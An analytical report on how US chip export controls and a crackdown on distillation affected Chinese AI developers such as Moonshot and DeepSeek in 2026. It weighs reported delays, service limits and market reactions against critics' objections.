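Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that the Chinese start-up Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American systems in July 2026. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a report based on unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

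That forecast allows a rough estimate of how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If the interval depended only on computing power, doubling it from six months to twelve would mean losing half that power. But some of the work, such as preparing data and testing the finished model, takes the same time however many chips a company has. If this work takes two of the six months, the other four would have to grow to ten, which implies a loss of 60%. A company in this position may have adapted its methods well, but it has also found another supply of chips.

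Distillation, by contrast, takes little computing power. If a developer trained a model the size of V4-Pro on ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, a figure chosen for illustration, the training would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of V4-Pro's pre-training. In the simple model of output, distillation raises A for the developer that copies, but only because the stronger model's owner has already used computing power to find out how to produce good answers. The copying developer's model can therefore be nearly as good as the stronger one even if that developer has far fewer chips. Distillation works best for catching up, since the copying developer needs a better model to learn from.

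The extent to which Chinese developers gained this way is disputed. In October, Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported that two new releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had benefited from distilling OpenAI's model. But researchers cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) said that the evidence for the earlier claims about Kimi K3 was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different models and a developer can distil another company's model and still innovate.

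When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The switch suggests that Moonshot finds distillation valuable, and shows that a block by two companies does not end the practice as long as others offer models nearly as good.

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and names both the export controls and the crackdown on distillation as causes. This is three months more than the upper end of DeepSeek's own estimate. At threefold progress per year, falling another three months behind is equivalent to losing about a quarter of one's computing power, and at tenfold progress to losing 44%. A nine-month lag would be noticeable but would not mean that Chinese developers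 could no longer compete. It would also be hard to determine how much each cause contributed, since both took hold in the same autumn.

### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers worried about their chip supply before the November rule existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reported on 12 November that they were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared new restrictions on remote use. They would have had little reason to hurry if domestic chips and better software had served them equally well.

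Later in the month, several companies reported delays or cut back their services:

| Company | What it said or did |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Said its next-generation model would be late and development would slow |
| Alibaba | Forecast slower cloud growth for the coming year, with a return to the earlier pace in 2028 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Was late with its next main model, GLM-5.5 |
| DeepSeek | Limited how much non-paying users could do |

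The statements from Tencent and Alibaba in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) deserve the most weight, since shareholders dislike such news and neither company had much reason to exaggerate it. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, blames the American chip restrictions for the slowdown. That is a reasonable reading of the cloud forecast, because a cloud company sells computing power and cannot grow quickly without more of it. A late model is weaker evidence of a shortage. Training runs can fail, and companies hold back disappointing models, even when they have enough chips, so a delay may have other causes.

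*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from China that DeepSeek cut off long conversations, capped daily use and limited message length to save computing power. These limits show that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand, even though V4's compressed cache let it serve long conversations with far fewer resources than earlier models needed. They do not show how much of the shortage the export controls caused, because American companies have also rationed their services, and restricting free users is an easy way to save money.

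Few leaders of Chinese laboratories have spoken on the record about the shortage. The clearest statement is still Liang's from July 2024, when he said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on chip shipments. The 2026 evidence from Moonshot comes from unnamed sources, who may want to influence policy in Washington or Beijing.

By early December the November rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and data centres with Chinese customers could keep serving them until February. The rule is therefore unlikely to have taken away many chips that Chinese developers were already using. The delays announced in November more likely reflect shortages that had built up over months, undelivered servers and the expectation of worse shortages. They support the claim that Chinese companies were short of computing power, and they fit the 2025 prediction that the controls would hurt when companies needed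 to expand. They are not yet evidence that the tighter November rules work.

A lasting effect would take longer to appear. If Moonshot normally needs six months for a major release, the first models it develops entirely after the February deadline would come out in about August 2027. Researchers could then compare companies that relied on foreign data centres with those that trained on domestic chips, as Meituan says it did. If the first group slows much more than the second, the loss of rented chips is the likely cause. If both slow equally, the end of distillation or some other shared problem is more plausible.

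### The reply from China and from critics of the controls

Chinese officials reject the reasons for the new measures. According to *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026), they called the spying claims in the Nvidia affair "purely unsubstantiated" and accused the United States of using them as a pretext for "technology blockades". The analysts Ng cites accept that Chinese AI companies may come under more pressure in the short term, but think the shock could also speed up the development of Chinese chips.

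Investors seem to have expected much the same. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026) reports that shares in the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell after Huang's resignation, while the chip designer Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%. The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics named stricter American controls on chips and chip-making equipment as a major risk for China's AI industry. Share prices reflect expected earnings, and while high-bandwidth memory is short, a Chinese chip maker can earn more from scarce chips without making many more of them.

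Critics can also point out that the controls cost companies outside China money. Nvidia gave up sales that had brought in $2.4 billion in a single quarter, although it has not said that the government forced it to. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia that had signed Chinese tenants under the old rules had to look for buyers for their chips. If American companies buy those chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power rises further. But Southeast Asian governments may conclude that depending on American chips is risky, and Huawei would then gain customers outside China once it has chips to spare.

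Another objection is that the policy is unstable. Within a year, the same administration allowed H200 sales, confirmed a restriction on Chinese companies abroad and then restricted rentals. The Associated Press reported that President Trump left for Asia on the day the government presented the November rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, and that he described relations with China as very good. Reuters noted that Nvidia's halt raised doubts about the licensing arrangement the two governments had negotiated. Beijing has good reason to plan for unreliable American supply, whatever Washington decides next. But a Chinese company may still put off a costly move to Huawei's software if it thinks Nvidia's chips could return within months. The incentive to build a domestic industry would be strongest if everyone believed the restrictions were permanent.
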